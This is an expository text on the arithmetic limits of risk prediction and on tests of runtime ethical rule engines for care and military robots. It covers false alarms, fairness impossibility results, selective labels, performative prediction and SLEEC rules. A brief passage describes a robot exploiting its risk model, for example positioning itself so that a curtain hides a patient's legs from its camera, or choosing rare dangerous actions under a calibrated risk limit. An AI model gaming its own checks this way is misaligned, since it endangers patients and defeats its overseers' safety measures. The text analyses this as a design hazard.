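A ward can narrow the uncertainty around a predicted risk of 8% by collecting better records. Some limits would remain even with perfect records, because they follow from arithmetic. These limits hold for any decision rule that acts on a risk score, including one a nurse applies in her head.

### When most alarms are false

Suppose that 1% of patient-hours on a ward contain a fall, and that the robot raises an alarm in 90% of those hours and in 5% of the others. Over 10,000 patient-hours, the sum goes like this:

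- 100 hours contain a fall, and the robot raises an alarm in 90 of them.
- 9,900 hours contain no fall, and the robot raises an alarm in 495 of them.
- Of the 585 alarms, 90 are true, and 90/585 is 15.4%.

About 85% of the alarms are false, although the robot raises a false alarm in only one safe hour in twenty. There are 99 safe hours for every unsafe one, so even a low error rate in safe hours produces more alarms than the falls do.

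Catching more falls would hardly change the share of alarms that are true, which would be about 17% even if the robot caught all 100. Cutting false alarms from 5% of safe hours to 1% would instead raise the share to 48%. These figures hold only if both error rates stay the same on the ward where the robot works. They may not if the patients there are frailer and more of them look unsteady without falling.

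An alarm that is right 15% of the time may still be worth answering, since 15% is above both the 5% and the 10% threshold. But on a ward with 20 patients, these rates produce about 28 alarms a day, 24 of them false. Nurses may stop hurrying, and the threshold formula leaves out this effect unless somebody includes it in the harm of a false alarm.

### Why two fairness demands conflict

The same kind of counting leads to a conflict over fairness. Suppose a court uses a score to label defendants high-risk or low-risk, and the defendants belong to two groups. Four quantities describe how the labels work in each group:

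- p is the base rate, the share of the group who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people labelled high-risk who do reoffend.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the court labels low-risk.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people who don't reoffend whom the court labels high-risk.

In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and the court labels pN × (1 − FNR) of them high-risk. These true positives make up a share PPV of all the high-risk labels, so there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives for each true one. Multiplying the two gives the number of false positives. Dividing that by the (1 − p)N people who don't reoffend gives

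FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used this equation to explain how the COMPAS score could be equally reliable for black and white defendants labelled high-risk and still produce more false positives among black defendants. However the score works, if two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ unless neither group has any false positives.

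Suppose the positive predictive value (PPV) is 60% and the false negative rate (FNR) is 30% in both groups, while the base rate is 50% in group A and 30% in group B. The false positive rate equals p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR), where p is the base rate. The last two factors multiply to 0.467 in both groups. The first factor is 1 for group A and 0.429 for group B, so the false positive rates are 46.7% and 20%.

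| Per 1,000 people | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffend, labelled high-risk | 350 | 210 |
| Don't reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| Don't reoffend, labelled high-risk | 233 | 140 |
| False positive rate | 46.7% | 20% |

People in group A who would never reoffend are more than twice as likely to get a high-risk label as such people in group B. The court can close this gap only by creating another. To lower group A's false positive rate to 20% at the same PPV, it would have to miss 70% of group A's reoffenders. If better data lowered the rate to 20% without missing more reoffenders, group A's PPV would rise to 78%, and a high-risk label would be stronger evidence of reoffending for group A than for group B.

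The court could also use a different threshold for each group. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) works through an example with the same two base rates and a calibrated score. Lowering group B's threshold to 30% raises its false positive rate to 26.9%, the same as group A's. But nobody in group A benefits, and a person in group B with a predicted risk of 31% is labelled high risk when a person in group A with the same risk is not.

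*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for scores without a threshold. It shows that three conditions can hold together only if the groups have equal base rates or the predictions are perfect. The first, calibration within groups, requires that 30% of the people with a score of 30% reoffend in each group, and so on for every score. The second, balance for the positive class, requires reoffenders to have the same average score in both groups. The third, balance for the negative class, requires the same of people who don't reoffend.

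A short calculation shows why. Let y be the average score of reoffenders and x the average score of everyone else. Calibration makes each group's average score equal to its base rate, so (1 − p)x + py = p, which rearranges to

x/(1 − y) = p/(1 − p)

Suppose a risk score's average in each group equals that group's base rate, p. If reoffenders average y and people who don't reoffend average x, then py + (1 − p)x = p, which rearranges to x/(1 − y) = p/(1 − p) when y is less than 1. If both groups have the same x and y, their base rates must therefore be equal, unless prediction is perfect (y = 1 and x = 0). For example, with base rates of 50% in group A and 30% in group B, if reoffenders average 0.70 in both groups, people who don't reoffend must average 0.30 in group A and 0.13 in group B.

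The proof holds even if the predictor uses the exact share of reoffenders among people with each record, so more data wouldn't help. It also applies when human officials assign the scores. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that the three conditions can hold approximately only when the base rates are nearly equal or the predictions are nearly perfect.

How much this matters depends on the gap between the base rates. If the base rates in the court's example were 10% and 11%, the false positive rates would be 5.2% and 5.8%, a difference few people would challenge in court. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) reports tests on 18 real-world datasets. When researchers allowed small disparities instead of none, they found many models that were roughly fair on measures that conflict in theory.

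Where the gap is large, better training doesn't close it. *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning* (2018) found that, on its own, ordinary training tends to produce scores that are calibrated within groups. As the learned score gets closer to the best possible one, it violates the other criteria more strongly. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) shows that when base rates differ, removing information about group membership from the data, both overall and within each outcome class, also removes everything that helps predict the outcome.

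### Which measure to give up

Each measure expresses a different idea of what a fair rule owes people.

| Equal across groups | Ethical claim |
|---|---|
| Calibration | A score should be the same evidence about anyone, so that people with equal scores can receive equal treatment |
| Positive predictive value | A high-risk label should be equally reliable whoever receives it |
| False positive rate | A rule should burden harmless people at the same rate in every group |
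| False negative rate | A rule should overlook people at risk, or people who pose one, at the same rate in every group |
| Ratio of the two error rates | A rule should be no more cautious about one group than another |
| Share labelled high-risk | Groups should receive a benefit or burden in equal proportion |

An instruction to "avoid discrimination" doesn't specify which of these criteria to use, and Loi and Christen argue that teaching it to engineers wouldn't work, because some form of discrimination is inevitable. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests choosing by purpose. Equal false negative rates may matter most for a screening test that leads only to a second look, and equal false positive rates for a decision to detain someone. Calibration matters most for a score that a doctor reads against a single threshold. The care robot's call prompts a second look but also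 intrudes on someone who asked to be left alone, so this advice could favor either equal false negative rates or equal false positive rates.

In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) argue that the impossibility results mostly reveal conflicts between bad criteria. They think a decision-maker should estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and then apply the same threshold to everyone. Error rates will usually differ between groups, because one group may have more people close to the threshold, where mistakes are common. Forcing the rates to match can mean treating low-risk people in one group as high-risk. They would also let a score use a person's sex when this improves accuracy. In data from Broward County, Florida, women with a score of seven reoffended about as often as men with a score of five, so a court that ignored sex would detain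 some women who posed less risk than men it released.

They don't treat the single threshold as a universal rule. If detention does more harm in one community than another, for example, that could justify different thresholds.

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, tests eleven fairness criteria on a case that seems unfair to nobody. Each person receives a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads, then goes at random to one of two rooms. The predictor reads the label and predicts heads if the chance is above 50%. In room A, 12 people have coins with a 75% chance of heads and 8 have coins with a 12.5% chance. In room B, 10 people have coins with a 60% chance and 10 have coins with a 40% chance. If the coins land heads exactly as often as expected, each room of 20 gets ten heads, so the base rates are equal.

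Even so, the false positive rate is 30% in room A and 40% in room B. The false negative rates are 10% and 40%, and the positive predictive values are 75% and 60%. The predictor does not use room membership, and no other predictor could be expected to do as well. Hedden concludes that none of the measures it violates is necessary for fairness. His argument leaves only one of the eleven measures, calibration within groups, as a possible requirement, though he allows that violating the others can be evidence of unfairness.

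According to a reply summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Hedden's argument doesn't apply to most machine learning systems in use. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* argues that even calibration isn't necessary, since we don't think a lack of it makes ordinary hiring unfairly biased.

The coin case seems to show that unequal error rates aren't unfair in themselves. But nobody knows a defendant's or patient's true risk. A higher error rate in one group may mean that its members are harder to predict, or that the designers collected worse data about them, and we can't tell which from the error rates alone.

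A score can also easily be calibrated and still be unfair. Corbett-Davies and Goel give the example of redlining, the illegal practice of refusing loans by neighbourhood. Suppose half the applicants in a neighbourhood have a 5% risk of default and half have a 35% risk. A bank that ignores their incomes can give them all a score of 20%, which is calibrated, and refuse them all, including the half whose risk is only 5%. Calibration also doesn't correct for biased records. If police arrest one group more often for the same minor offences, a score calibrated to arrests will overstate how often that group offends.

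### Outcomes that nobody sees

These calculations all assume that we know who fell and who reoffended, but an earlier decision often prevents us from observing the outcome. As *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains, a court that detains a defendant before trial never sees what he would have done if released. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) credits Lakkaraju and co-workers with formalising this selective labels problem for machine learning in 2017. Medical researchers had long studied a similar problem, verification bias, which arises when only some patients get a definitive diagnostic test.

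Suppose judges release 600 of 1,000 defendants and 120 of those reoffend. The reoffending rate among released defendants is 20%, but the rate if all 1,000 were released could be anywhere from 12%, if none of the other 400 would have reoffended, to 52%, if all of them would have. Data on more defendants doesn't narrow that range if judges still detain 40% of them. *Hidden Tails* (2026) calculates ranges of this kind for tail risk, the average loss in the worst share of cases. It also ranks the missing outcomes by how much uncertainty each would remove relative to the cost of finding it out, so an organisation can decide which to investigate first.

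Researchers can get a single figure by assuming that detained defendants would have behaved like released ones with the same records. This assumption is often doubtful, since judges react to things the records omit. Researchers can also compare judges, because a lenient judge releases some of the people a strict one would detain.

A 2026 study of neurological patients, *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, compared a model's predictions with experts' guesses in cases where a treatment decision had hidden whether the patient would have recovered. This may be the best available check, but for those patients it makes the model closer to a predictor of expert judgement than of outcomes, so the model can share the experts' mistakes.

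Retraining a model only on the cases it accepts can make it worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) constructs an example in which every accepted case has a good outcome. Each round of retraining then favours the most extreme model allowed, because the data contain no bad outcomes and no rejected cases.

The care robot has a similar problem. If a nurse comes and the patient doesn't fall, the log doesn't show whether the call was needless or prevented a fall. Staff who answer the alarms therefore can't count the 495 false ones calculated earlier.

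### Predictions that change what happens

A prediction is performative if making it or acting on it changes the outcome. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of a navigation app's fastest route, which becomes congested because so many drivers take it.

Suppose a patient has an 8% risk of falling if nobody comes and a 3% risk if a nurse does, and the robot calls a nurse when the predicted risk is above 5%. A model trained on old records predicts 8%, so the robot calls, and about 3% of such patients fall. The model now looks badly calibrated only because the calls worked. If engineers retrain it on the new records, it predicts 3%, the robot doesn't call, and the rate returns to 8%. No prediction can match the resulting rate, because predictions above 5% lead to a rate of 3% and all others lead to a rate of 8%.

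The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because forecasts can change the outcomes they predict. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that calibrated predictions are always possible if the model may randomise, however abruptly the predictions change the outcomes. The proof assumes that predictions affect outcomes but not the information used to make the predictions, and that the designers can deploy models and observe the outcomes.

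On the ward, his method of construction could produce a model that predicts exactly 5% in 40% of cases and slightly above 5% in the rest. The robot would then call 60% of the time, and the fall rate would be 0.4 × 8% + 0.6 × 3%, or 5%, as predicted. An auditor who grouped nearly equal predictions would find nothing wrong, even though the robot would be leaving 40% of these patients with an 8% risk when a call would have cut it to 3%.

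In Perdomo's example, a calibrated predictor has an average squared error of about 0.25, the largest that any predictor could have there. Two other predictors each have an error of 0.01. One always predicts that the event won't happen, which makes it happen 1% of the time, and the other always predicts that it will, which makes it happen 99% of the time. These two are equally accurate, but if the event is a fall, a hospital would much rather have the first.

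Repeated retraining doesn't solve this. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that a broad class of learning methods converges on a performatively stable model, one that no other model outperforms on the data the stable model itself produces. But Perdomo's calibrated predictor is also performatively stable, and it has the largest possible error.

Predictions can also be self-fulfilling. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer dying cancer patients. It decides to treat only the patients a model expects to live longest, and these patients have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws it from the patients who benefit most.

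As an invented example, suppose that when everyone received radiotherapy, 60% of patients with slow tumours and 40% of those with fast tumours survived six months. If patients with fast tumours then go untreated, their survival rate drops to 20%. With equally large groups, the chance that the model ranks a random survivor above a random non-survivor, counting ties as half, rises from 60% to 71%. A hospital that monitored only this figure would conclude that the model had improved, even though more patients were dying.

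van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that this can happen in a simple setting where doctors previously treated everyone or no one and the model divides patients into two types. They also showed that a model which is well calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for decisions, because using it has changed nothing. Hospitals that withdraw models when their calibration slips may therefore be withdrawing some of the ones that help.

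Self-fulfilling predictions can also hide medical progress. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical rule that denies ECMO, a scarce treatment that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, to anyone with a predicted survival below 10%. If stem-cell transplant patients with severe lung failure fall below that threshold, they stop receiving ECMO. Even if the treatment later improved enough to save them, the records would never show it. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced, which leaves less data to learn from.

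A better predictor would output two risks for each patient, one with the action and one without. For the woman on the ward these would be 3% and 8%, and neither changes when the robot starts calling. But nobody observes both outcomes for the same patient, so the designers need an experiment or strong assumptions to estimate the difference.

### New conditions and exploited errors

A distribution shift is any difference between the world and a model's training data. Deploying the model is only one possible cause, and some shifts are easy to correct. Suppose a hospital moves a model that predicts falls from a ward with a base rate of 1% to one with a base rate of 0.2%, and nothing else changes. A prediction of 8% has odds of 0.08/0.92, or 0.087. Multiplying by the ratio of the new ward's base-rate odds to the old ward's, about 0.198, gives odds of 0.017 and a corrected risk of 1.7%.

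This correction assumes that the model's inputs for patients who fall are distributed the same way on both wards, and likewise for patients who don't fall. If the second ward uses a new sedative that makes steady-looking patients fall, the old records won't show this effect. The hospital has to collect new records, and until enough patients have fallen, nobody can measure how wrong the model's predictions are.

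A different problem appears when a machine searches for the action with the lowest predicted risk. Suppose 100 actions all have a true risk of 8%, and the model's estimates scatter around it independently in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The lowest estimate will average about 3%, compared with about 6.9% if there were only two actions. The machine's choice looks safer as it considers more options, even though all of them are equally risky.

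Designers can correct for this if they know how large the random errors are. Errors with a pattern are worse. For example, a robot that chooses where to stand could lower the predicted risk by moving to where a curtain hides the patient's legs from its camera.

Calibration doesn't prevent this. Suppose 1,000 actions each have a predicted risk of 1%, but 990 have a true risk of 0.5% and ten have a true risk of 50.5%. The average true risk is 1%, so the prediction is calibrated. If the robot must save as much nursing time as it can without exceeding a predicted risk of 1%, and the ten dangerous actions save the most time, it will choose one of them whenever it can. A check on randomly chosen actions would probably miss this problem, since it would rarely include one of the ten.

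People also exploit predictors. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* gives another example, in which the number of books in a home helps predict how well a child will do at school, so a family can buy books to raise the prediction. This resembles Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Whether the prediction is still right afterwards depends on whether the child reads the books.

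### What the remedies guarantee

Conformal prediction gives a list of plausible outcomes instead of a single prediction. The designers set aside some past cases and measure the misfit between the model's prediction and the true outcome in each. They choose a cut-off high enough to include, say, 90% of these misfits. For a new patient, the list contains every outcome whose misfit would be within the cut-off. The list will include the true outcome at least 90% of the time, however poor the model is, provided the new and past cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information.

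For rare events, this guarantee can be worthless. If 1% of patient-hours contain a fall, a system that lists only "no fall" for everybody is right 99% of the time and misses every fall. The designers can fix this by using past falls to set a separate cut-off for "fall". With 99 past falls, setting the cut-off at the 90th smallest misfit guarantees that the list includes "fall" for at least 90% of future falls. But this guarantee does not limit false alarms, and a bad model could meet it by listing "fall" for every patient.

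The guarantee is also an average over patients. It could hold for only half of the cases in a group that makes up a tenth of the ward, and about 94% of the cases in the rest. Exchangeability fails if the robot's calls prevent falls that would have happened under the previous system, or if the set-aside cases include only patients with recorded outcomes.

With abstention, also called selective prediction, a model makes no decision in some cases. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (2026) describes ranking cases by confidence or estimated risk of error and accepting only those with high enough confidence or low enough risk. With suitable test data, designers can limit the error rate among accepted cases. People still have to decide the remaining cases, which are the hardest.

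Abstention can also treat groups very differently. If Hedden's predictor abstained on every case with a chance between 30% and 70%, it would refer everyone in room B and nobody in room A. Checking which system abstains better also requires many true outcomes. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* analyses a model in which proving which of two systems is better on a large set of cases requires the true outcomes of about half of them, and any method certain to find the answer has to look at almost all. For the care robot, abstaining means calling the nurse, which the patient has refused.

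Recalibration adjusts a model's scores to match how often the event has recently happened. For example, it lowers a score of 8% to 4% if 4% of the patients given that score fall. A stronger version, multicalibration, does this for many overlapping groups at once. The correction's accuracy depends on the sample. Among 1,000 independent patient-hours with a true risk of 8%, chance alone can move the observed rate by 1.7 points either way. Recalibration also adds no information about individual patients, so it would leave unchanged a model that gives everyone the ward's base rate. It does not remove the conflict between calibration and equal error rates.

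Recalibrating to the new records also made the robot alternate between calling and staying silent. To keep measuring the risk without a call, the ward could have the robot stay silent in a random 5% of the hours when it would normally call. In 1,000 such hours, the robot would stay silent for 50, which would cause about 2.5 extra falls if the risk is 8% without a call and 3% with one. The ward would have to decide whether it may impose those falls on patients to keep its predictor accurate, and whether to ask them first.

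## Tests of rule engines that apply ethical rules at runtime

Designers can also give a machine written rules to follow. A rule such as "if a patient asks for help, call a nurse" doesn't need a predicted risk or a threshold. Software called a rule engine takes a list of conditions marked true or false, works out which rules apply, and returns the actions they require. Runtime enforcement means doing this while the machine operates and overriding the machine's own plans where necessary. Researchers have tested several such engines, and the logic generally works, but in most of the tests people rather than sensors supplied the conditions.

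### Checking an action before taking it

*An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, 2009) describes a prototype governor that keeps a military robot's use of lethal force within the laws of war and the rules of engagement. The governor represents each constraint as a logical formula. If it has to intervene, it warns the human operator of a possible violation and notifies the robot's planning system, which can then look for another plan.

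A governor can apply a constraint only if the relevant facts are already established. For example, the laws of war require the harm from an attack to be proportionate to the military objective. In *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, Nallur (2020) found no governor that could make the inferences needed to judge proportionality.

Vanderelst and Winfield built a humanoid robot that used simulation to predict whether its actions would break ethical rules. Nallur describes how they programmed it with the three laws from Isaac Asimov's science-fiction stories. In order of priority, the robot must not harm a human or let one come to harm, must obey orders, and must protect itself. Its ordinary software set a goal such as delivering a package, broke the goal into tasks, and turned the tasks into movements. They added a "consequence engine" containing a model of the world and of the robot.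 Every few seconds, the engine simulated what would happen if the robot carried on, and gave a negative score to any outcome that broke a law, with the largest penalty for breaking the first. If the outcome was bad, the engine interrupted the robot and gave it new goals, and the robot returned to its old goals after meeting the new ones.

They then put the robot in situations where its own plans, or the actions of others, would lead to harm. Nallur worries mainly that the design is fragile, because even a typing error in the scores could reverse the robot's priorities. For example, if the penalties for breaking the three laws were 100, 10 and 1, and a programmer typed 1,000 instead of 10, the robot would obey an order to hurt someone.

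### Proving that the code follows the rules

Model checking can catch that sort of mistake. A model checker searches every possible run of a model of the system for one that breaks a stated requirement, while an ordinary test covers only some runs. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, report using one on a governor that also followed Asimov's laws. The governor had to choose between two or three tasks. Under each law, either task in a pair could be better, or the two could be equally good. The checker went through the combinations and confirmed that the governor broke the third law only when every alternative broke the first or second.

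They also checked the 2016 agent that ranks its ethical principles, using a scenario in which an uncrewed aircraft makes an emergency landing. The agent's policy treats harming people as worst, followed by harming animals, damaging the aircraft and damaging property. The aircraft might be able to land in an empty field, on an empty road, under power lines or among people. The checker confirmed that, whichever of these were available, the aircraft made the choice the researchers wanted, such as using the road only when there was no empty field. This tested the ranking as well as the code, since the researchers had decided beforehand which landing was right. In both studies, however, the program received labels for which task was safer or which field contained people.

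A program can also apply a principle correctly and still do something terrible. Dennis and Fisher give the example of a smart home that followed the doctrine of double effect, a principle from Catholic theology for actions with both good and bad effects. Among other things, the doctrine requires that the good outweigh the bad and that the bad effect not be the means to the good one. In the example, a fire starts when it is dark, and people need the lights on to escape. The designers valued people's safety at +10 and having the lights on at −1, because the lights use electricity, so turning them on and evacuating scores +9. But having the lights on counts as a bad effect, and it is the means by which people escape, so the doctrine forbids the plan and the house doesn't evacuate people.

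Each line of this model looks reasonable, and many people would have approved it. Dennis and Fisher conclude that a system still needs checking after the people it affects have approved its values. One safeguard is to check the program against a list of cases where the right action is obvious, such as evacuating during a fire, whether by day or night.

The developers couldn't agree on how to fix the smart home case. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating electricity use as a separate effect of having the lights on. That use would still lose 1 point, but it would no longer be the means of escape. This is a sensible fix, although it means changing the description of the situation until the principle gives the answer everyone already knew.

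### From a principle to an "unless" clause

Much recent work on rule engines uses social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural (SLEEC) rules. Townsend and colleagues proposed these rules in 2022, along with a procedure for deriving them. Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues summarise the procedure in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2024). A group that may include ethicists, lawyers and experts in the field first lists the principles that matter in the setting and what the robot can do. The group then drafts a rule, looks for conflicts, and refines the rule until none remain.

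*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) includes a step in which the group chooses a proxy for each principle. For instance, a user's assent might stand in for autonomy because the robot can detect it by voice recognition.

The standard example comes from a nursing home. A user tells the robot to open the curtains, and respect for autonomy suggests that it should. But she might be undressed, so the group adds an exception to protect her privacy. She might also be so distressed that opening the curtains matters more than privacy, which calls for an exception to the exception. The full rule is:

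- If the user asks the robot to open the curtains, it opens them,
- unless she is undressed, in which case it leaves them closed and explains why,
- unless she is highly distressed, in which case it opens them.

Each "unless" line is a hedge clause. Troquard and colleagues translate such rules into classical logic, and the wording matters. "Open the curtains unless she is undressed" strictly covers only what happens if she is dressed. People usually take it to mean that the curtains stay closed otherwise, but a speaker could add "and if she is undressed, it depends" without contradiction. The rule needs an "in which case" clause to settle what the robot does if she is undressed.

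Let C0 be the condition that triggers the rule, C1 and C2 the conditions of the two hedge clauses, and O0, O1 and O2 the actions that go with them. The translation is:

- If C0 is true and C1 is false, do O0.
- If C0 and C1 are true and C2 is false, do O1.
- If C0, C1 and C2 are all true, do O2.

The robot therefore opens the curtains for a dressed user who asks, whether or not she is distressed. If she is undressed, it opens them only if she is highly distressed, and otherwise leaves them closed and explains why. A standard logic program gives the same answers. Troquard and colleagues also proved that deciding whether a set of these rules requires an action is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large set.

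In this translation, a later hedge clause counts only if all the earlier ones are true as well. That makes no difference to the curtains, because the robot opens them for a dressed user anyway. It makes a large difference to a rule that De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, wrote for a robot that leads exercise sessions:

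- If the patient isn't exercising, the robot shows the next exercise after one minute,
- unless she did fewer repetitions than expected, in which case it encourages her,
- unless it has already encouraged her, in which case it asks on its screen what she would like to do,
- unless the exercises have caused her physical problems, in which case it suspends the session and alerts a nurse.

If a patient completes all her repetitions but hurts her knee, the first "unless" condition is false, so the robot waits a minute and shows her the next exercise. If she stops early because of her knee, the robot encourages her to continue, and it alerts a nurse only if it had encouraged her before. De Sanctis and colleagues chose this order so that the robot can tell low motivation from injury before it interrupts a session. They add that severe physical problems belong in the robot's main program, not in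 these rules.

In the rule language that Calinescu and colleagues use, the last true "unless" condition decides the action instead, so the robot would alert the nurse in all of these cases. A nurse who approved the rule in English would probably expect this. The two groups' engines could each pass every test against their own logic and still act differently for the same injured patient.

### Testing the rules themselves

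Logic alone can reveal some bad rules. Calinescu and colleagues give the example of a home robot that must call emergency services within two minutes of a smoke alarm. A second rule requires it to call within four minutes if it finds someone on the floor. If that person doesn't assent, however, the robot must not call until several minutes have passed. If someone falls and refuses help, and the smoke alarm then goes off, the robot can't obey both rules. An automated tool found this conflict by comparing the rules in pairs. Calinescu and colleagues suggest cutting the ban to one minute, which leaves the robot time to call about the fire.

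A second tool, which analyses the whole set of rules together with a list of things the robot must be able to do, found a worse problem. The robot could never call an ambulance for an unconscious person, because that person can't assent. The designers had used assent as a proxy for autonomy, and the proxy failed when a call mattered most. The repaired rule forbids the call only if the person is responsive and doesn't assent.

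That repair requires the robot to detect whether someone is responsive. Calinescu and colleagues suggest that it could ask "Are you okay?" and use a deep-learning model to look for a response. The repaired rule therefore also depends on a condition classifier, whose mistake could leave an unconscious woman on the floor. The logical tools can show that the rule needs this condition, but not how often the robot will judge it correctly.

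Designers can also check a planned robot against its rules before building it. In an example from Calinescu and colleagues, engineers accidentally design the robot to finish its current task before responding to an emergency. The checker produces a sequence of events in which the robot keeps fetching ingredients after someone has fallen and calls for help only after the four-minute limit has passed.

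### Nine rules for a care robot

The most complete test of a SLEEC rule engine is SLEEC@run.time, which De Sanctis and colleagues designed for a humanoid robot in a rehabilitation centre. The robot helps patients with diabetes follow a diet and an exercise programme, using a camera, a microphone and data from a smartwatch. Its nine rules cover greetings, privacy, exercise, requests for data, and food. For instance, the robot refuses to provide food between meals unless the patient has low glucose. It then brings an approved snack and informs the nurse.

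The system runs alongside the robot's own software in a loop:

1. A monitor collects data from the robot and turns it into conditions, such as "the patient isn't exercising".
2. An enforcer sends the conditions to a program that runs the rules as a formal model and returns the actions they require.
3. An executor translates these actions into tasks, which the robot carries out before anything else it had planned.

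People can upload a new set of rules without rewriting the rest of the robot's software. De Sanctis and colleagues say the loop keeps the robot in an "ethics-respectful" region, which they define as the situations that trigger no rule, assuming the rules are complete. Even if the rules are complete, the monitor can miss a condition. If it misses a patient's low glucose, for example, no rule fires, and the log looks the same as it would for a healthy patient.

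To check the rules, the researchers interviewed four academics who worked in areas related to computer science and had published on SLEEC rules. No patients or nurses took part. The experts found the rules generally clear and correct, and improved several of them. One suggested a rule for patients who complain of tiredness. The robot now encourages such a patient unless she has said she prefers to exercise in silence.

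The experts disagreed about the data-sharing rule, under which the robot shares a patient's training or medical data with a person who asks for it, unless the patient hasn't consented or that person isn't authorised. De Sanctis and colleagues first listed this exception as serving autonomy. One expert objected that it was a legal requirement and didn't promote autonomy, while two others thought it did protect autonomy. The researchers accepted the first expert's objection. The remaining expert pointed out that a principle might apply to the patient, to the person asking, or to both, so the researchers also recorded who each principle applied to.

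The robot behaved the same way on either view, which shows that people can agree on a rule without agreeing on the reason for it. The reason could still matter later, for example if a doctor needs the data of an unconscious patient who never gave consent. Staff who see the exception as protecting autonomy might ask what the patient would have wanted, while staff who see it as a legal requirement would consult a lawyer.

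For the main test, the researchers generated 750 cases by giving random values to the conditions in the rules. They worked out the correct actions for each case from the logic of the rules, and the system's actions matched in all 750. A system that failed in 0.4% of cases like these would have had about a 95% chance of failing at least once, so the result is good evidence that the code follows the logic.

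The system took 76.1 milliseconds on average, and at most 104, to turn a change in conditions into a command for the robot. Running the rules took only 1.68 milliseconds of that, and passing messages and updating data took most of the rest. To see how the delay grows, De Sanctis and colleagues generated 110 artificial rule sets, ranging from 20 to 1,200 clauses, and ran 50 cases on each. The time needed to run the rules grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses. This hardly matters for the care robot, whose nine rules have 23 clauses, but sets with about 300 clauses took around 300 milliseconds.

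In all these tests, a program bypassed the robot's perception by supplying the conditions directly, and recorded the robot's intended actions. This was partly to keep perception errors from affecting the results. It is a reasonable way to test a rule engine, and it shows that correct conditions lead to the action the rules require. The tests don't establish that a robot can tell whether a patient is distressed, or that the required action is ethical.

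The researchers also demonstrated the exercise rule on a real humanoid robot, which showed an exercise and asked the user how to proceed. They didn't demonstrate the other eight rules on the robot, and this prototype couldn't yet handle delays or deadlines such as the one-minute rest.

### When the robot gets a condition wrong

Some conditions in these rules are easy to detect. A system can detect mealtime with a clock, and a room that is "too warm" with a thermometer, once somebody has chosen a temperature (De Sanctis and colleagues chose 26°C). It is much harder to detect whether a patient is in REM sleep, or whether she is "particularly distressed", which under one of the mealtime rules entitles her to a different dish.

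Errors add up when a rule depends on several conditions. Suppose a robot judges each of three conditions correctly 95% of the time, and its errors are independent. It gets all three right about 86% of the time (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95). With ten conditions, that falls to about 60%.

Not every error changes what the robot does. For the curtain rule, the three conditions are whether the user has asked, whether she is undressed, and whether she is highly distressed. If she really has asked, the same error rates give these results:

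| User's actual state | Right action | Chance that the robot takes it |
|---|---|---|
| Dressed, highly distressed | Open | 94.8% |
| Dressed, not highly distressed | Open | 90.5% |
| Undressed, highly distressed | Open | 90.5% |
| Undressed, not highly distressed | Leave closed and explain | 85.7% |

The robot performs worst when the first hedge clause should apply. In 9.3% of these cases, it opens the curtains on an undressed user because it misclassifies her as dressed or highly distressed. In another 5%, it fails to detect her request, so the curtains stay closed but she gets no explanation.

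Real errors probably aren't independent. A dark room might make the robot misjudge both a user's clothes and her face. If its errors always occurred together, it would get all three conditions right 95% of the time, and if no two ever did, 85%. The 86% figure, which assumes independence, is close to the worst case. Designers therefore need to measure both how common errors are and how often they occur together, using patients like those the robot will serve, because distribution shift can change both.

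Hedge clauses usually deal with rare situations, so they have the same false-alarm problem as the fall predictor. Suppose that 1,000 undressed users ask for the curtains to be opened and 20 of them are highly distressed. A classifier that is right 95% of the time in either state will detect 19 of the 20, but it will also mark 49 of the other 980 as highly distressed. Even if the robot judges everything else correctly, it will open the curtains for 68 users, including 49 whose privacy it should have protected.

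The rule engine may also treat a 51% chance that a user is undressed the same as a 99% chance, because both can reach it as "true". Someone has to choose the probability at which a condition counts as true, and as with the fall alarm, the choice depends on how bad each mistake would be. A rule written in words still depends on this threshold, but the threshold is inside the classifier, where the ethicists and lawyers who wrote the rule are less likely to see it. A language model that reads a written policy may avoid the translation into logic, but it still has to determine whether each condition holds.

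### Conditions that come in degrees

Some conditions are hard to judge because they are vague. A patient in a nightgown is somewhere between dressed and undressed, and a better camera wouldn't change that. In *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, Assadi and Inverardi (2026) handle such conditions with fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true, with a value between 0 and 1.

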